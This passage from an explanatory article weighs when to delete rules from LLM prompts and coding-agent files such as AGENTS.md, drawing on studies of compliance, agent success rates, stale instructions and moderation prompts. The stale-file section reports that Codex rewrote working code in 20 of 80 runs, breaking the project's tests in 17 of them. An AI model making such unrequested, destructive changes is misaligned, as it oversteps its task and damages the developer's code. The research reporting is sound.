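Here f(r) is average compliance with all the requirements, including those left out of the prompt. If the omitted ones weren't scored, the search could raise f(r) by dropping the requirements the model tends to fail.

Nineteen switches have 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) combinations, far too many to try them all, so the optimiser uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a standard search method. It tries a few combinations, divides them into better and worse ones, and estimates how often each switch is on in each group. It then favours new combinations that resemble the better group more than the worse one.

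The researchers compared this with an optimiser that uses the same compliance scores to rewrite the prompt. The table shows average compliance for Llama-3.3-70B, with prompt length in tokens in brackets.

| Task | 19 requirements stated | Subset chosen by search | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 75.4% (342) | 77.3% (187) | 84.2% (337) |
| Travel advice | 80.3% (299) | 81.0% (170) | 81.1% (281) |
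| Product descriptions | 83.5% (303) | 92.2% (147) | 91.3% (220) |

Choosing a subset raised compliance by 3.8 points on average. Yang and colleagues report that it cut the number of tokens by 41 to 45 percent, although the lengths in their table imply 43 to 51 percent. Roughly half of each prompt was therefore unnecessary for this model, at least by this measure. But most of the gain in compliance came from product descriptions, and the gain on travel advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Rewriting the prompts raised compliance more, by 5.8 points on average, and kept most of the text. The rewritten prompts put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones, and only sometimes dropped any. A developer with an unwieldy prompt might therefore do better to reorganise it before cutting it.

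The search also handles rare cases poorly. It used 30 inputs per task, so a requirement that applies to 1 percent of inputs has a 74 percent chance of applying to none of them. Even if it applies to one, it counts as met on the other 29, so dropping it barely lowers the score. The score also gives a warning about a dangerous activity the same weight as a preference about formatting.

### Coding agents with and without instruction files

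The most practical tests of deletion concern coding agents. Many software projects contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads before it starts work. The file may describe the project's structure, list the tools to use and set rules for writing and testing code. Deleting the file removes everything in it at once.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written files like AGENTS.md. Each agent worked with no file, with a file written by a language model, and with the developers' own file. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

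| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average and the generated files lowered it by 2 points, but neither difference was statistically significant. The generated files made the work 23 percent more expensive on average, and the developers' files made it up to 19 percent more expensive.

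Yet the agents followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, but a developer who cares which tool the agent uses would still lose something by deleting the file.

The generated files partly repeated the projects' other documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed that documentation, adding a generated file raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents they tested this way. The researchers recommend leaving out generated files and limiting the rest to what an agent can't learn elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

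They also deleted one type of content at a time from the generated files, using GPT-5.2. On the 138 tasks, deleting the instructions about testing cut the cost by 21 percent and lowered success from 68.1 to 66.7 percent. Deleting the project overview lowered success to 62.3 percent, or eight fewer tasks. The researchers conclude that no single type of content matters much for success, because none of the changes was significant. But a p-value of 0.15 does not show that the overview was useless.

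Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no context file, the full file and a set of reference pages that the agent could consult. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were tested on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with three runs per task. Claude Code's success rate was 55.6 percent with the full file and 53.3 percent without a file, while Codex's was 56.9 percent with the full file and 58.8 percent without one. A study of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43 percent of the time, and Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it.

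A single rule may also seem to do little because the agent responds partly to having rules at all. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which random rules helped coding agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If so, an agent might perform just as well after a developer deletes any one rule, but worse after the developer deletes them all.

#### When the file is out of date

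Keeping a rule is also risky, because it can become outdated. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

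Before the code changes, deleting such a line would probably make little difference, because an agent can see the project's convention in the existing code. Once the code changes, the line starts to cause mistakes. Deleting it is one remedy, but Xu and Wu found another that does not require finding the outdated lines. They added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagrees with it. With that sentence, 91.4 percent of choices matched the code, up from 4.2 percent, and all the tests passed.

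### Why an unnecessary rule may be needed later

A removal test covers one model, one prompt and one set of inputs. Yang and colleagues found that large drops in compliance after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An edit elsewhere in the prompt can also reduce compliance with an unstated requirement. In the invented shop, the rule that faulty products are urgent helped cover messages about damage. If the shop deletes the damage rule and later narrows the faulty-products rule to electrical products, a broken cup may no longer count as urgent, and the person making the second edit would have no reason to check for that.

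Deleting an instruction is also risky when it applies only to rare inputs. Suppose the model breaks a deleted rule half the time that the rule applies. If the rule applies to 20 percent of inputs, a reader who catches every violation needs to read 29 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, according to Yang and colleagues' inspection formula. If it applies to only 2 percent and the reader misses half the violations, the reader needs 598 outputs. Someone would have to repeat the reading after every update, so deletion is much safer when a program can check the outputs.

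An old rule can also lose its purpose when the model improves. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past mistakes by coding agents, with and without the written rule or automatic check that had been added to prevent each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the mistake did not happen even without the fix. In the fourth, which involved outdated counts in the documentation, the mistake returned whenever the automatic check was missing. This is weak evidence for deleting rules, because only one of the three mistakes that did not recur had been fixed with a written rule, and each condition had three runs. A mistake that happens half the time would be absent from all three runs one time in eight.

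The same problem affects evidence for keeping rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports that, over 11 working sessions, no mistake returned after a team had written rules against it. Some of those mistakes might not have returned even without the rules. The team also found that new members could start with everything the others had learned, a benefit that does not depend on any one answer.

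### Rules that people need to read and edit

Some rules in a prompt are meant for people as well as for the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) discusses online platforms that put their moderation policy in a prompt and have a language model apply it. Much of the appeal is that a platform can change its moderation by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model.

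An online forum might have a rule against advertising and use a model that would remove advertisements without being given the rule. A developer could delete the rule from the prompt without changing any decisions. But members can read the rule, cite it in an appeal and vote to change it. If they later decide to allow advertisements on Fridays, a moderator can edit the rule in the prompt. If the rule is only on a public page, someone may update the page and forget that the model isn't given it.

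This is a good reason to keep the rule in the prompt, as long as the model responds to the edit. It may not, since some guard models kept their verdicts after the violated rule was removed. In that case, the written rule would give members a false sense of control, so the forum should test the change on real posts before relying on it.

Neumann and colleagues doubt that a prompt can provide accountability by itself. The platform's instructions rank below those of the company that made the model, and some moderators may keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade. Communities may also start wording their rules to suit the model rather than their members. The researchers argue that language models should only assist human moderators and that people should be able to contest decisions. They base this on reasoning about governance rather than an experiment, but they point to a purpose of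 written rules, accountability, that removal tests don't measure.

### Which rules to delete

Deletion has the most support for rules that are out of date or only describe what the model can find without them. Deleting a rule that applies to every answer, such as putting a summary first, is also reasonable if the model still follows it on many inputs with the whole list of rules removed and a program would catch any change. A developer can usually keep only one copy of a duplicated rule, although repetition may help in long conversations. Kutomanov describes an experiment with older models in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points.

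It is better to keep the rule when the model could not guess it, as with McMillan's comment, or when a violation would be rare but serious. The same is true when people need to change the model's behaviour by editing the policy, or when nobody will check the answers after the rule is deleted.

Some rules work better as code than as text. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a system that raised compliance from 67.0 to 88.3 percent by turning written instructions for coding agents into automatic checks. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers continue testing every requirement, whether or not the prompt states it, whenever the model or prompt changes, so that they can restore a deleted rule if the model stops following it. Developers deleting several rules should test the deletions together, since each rule may look unnecessary only because the others are still there.
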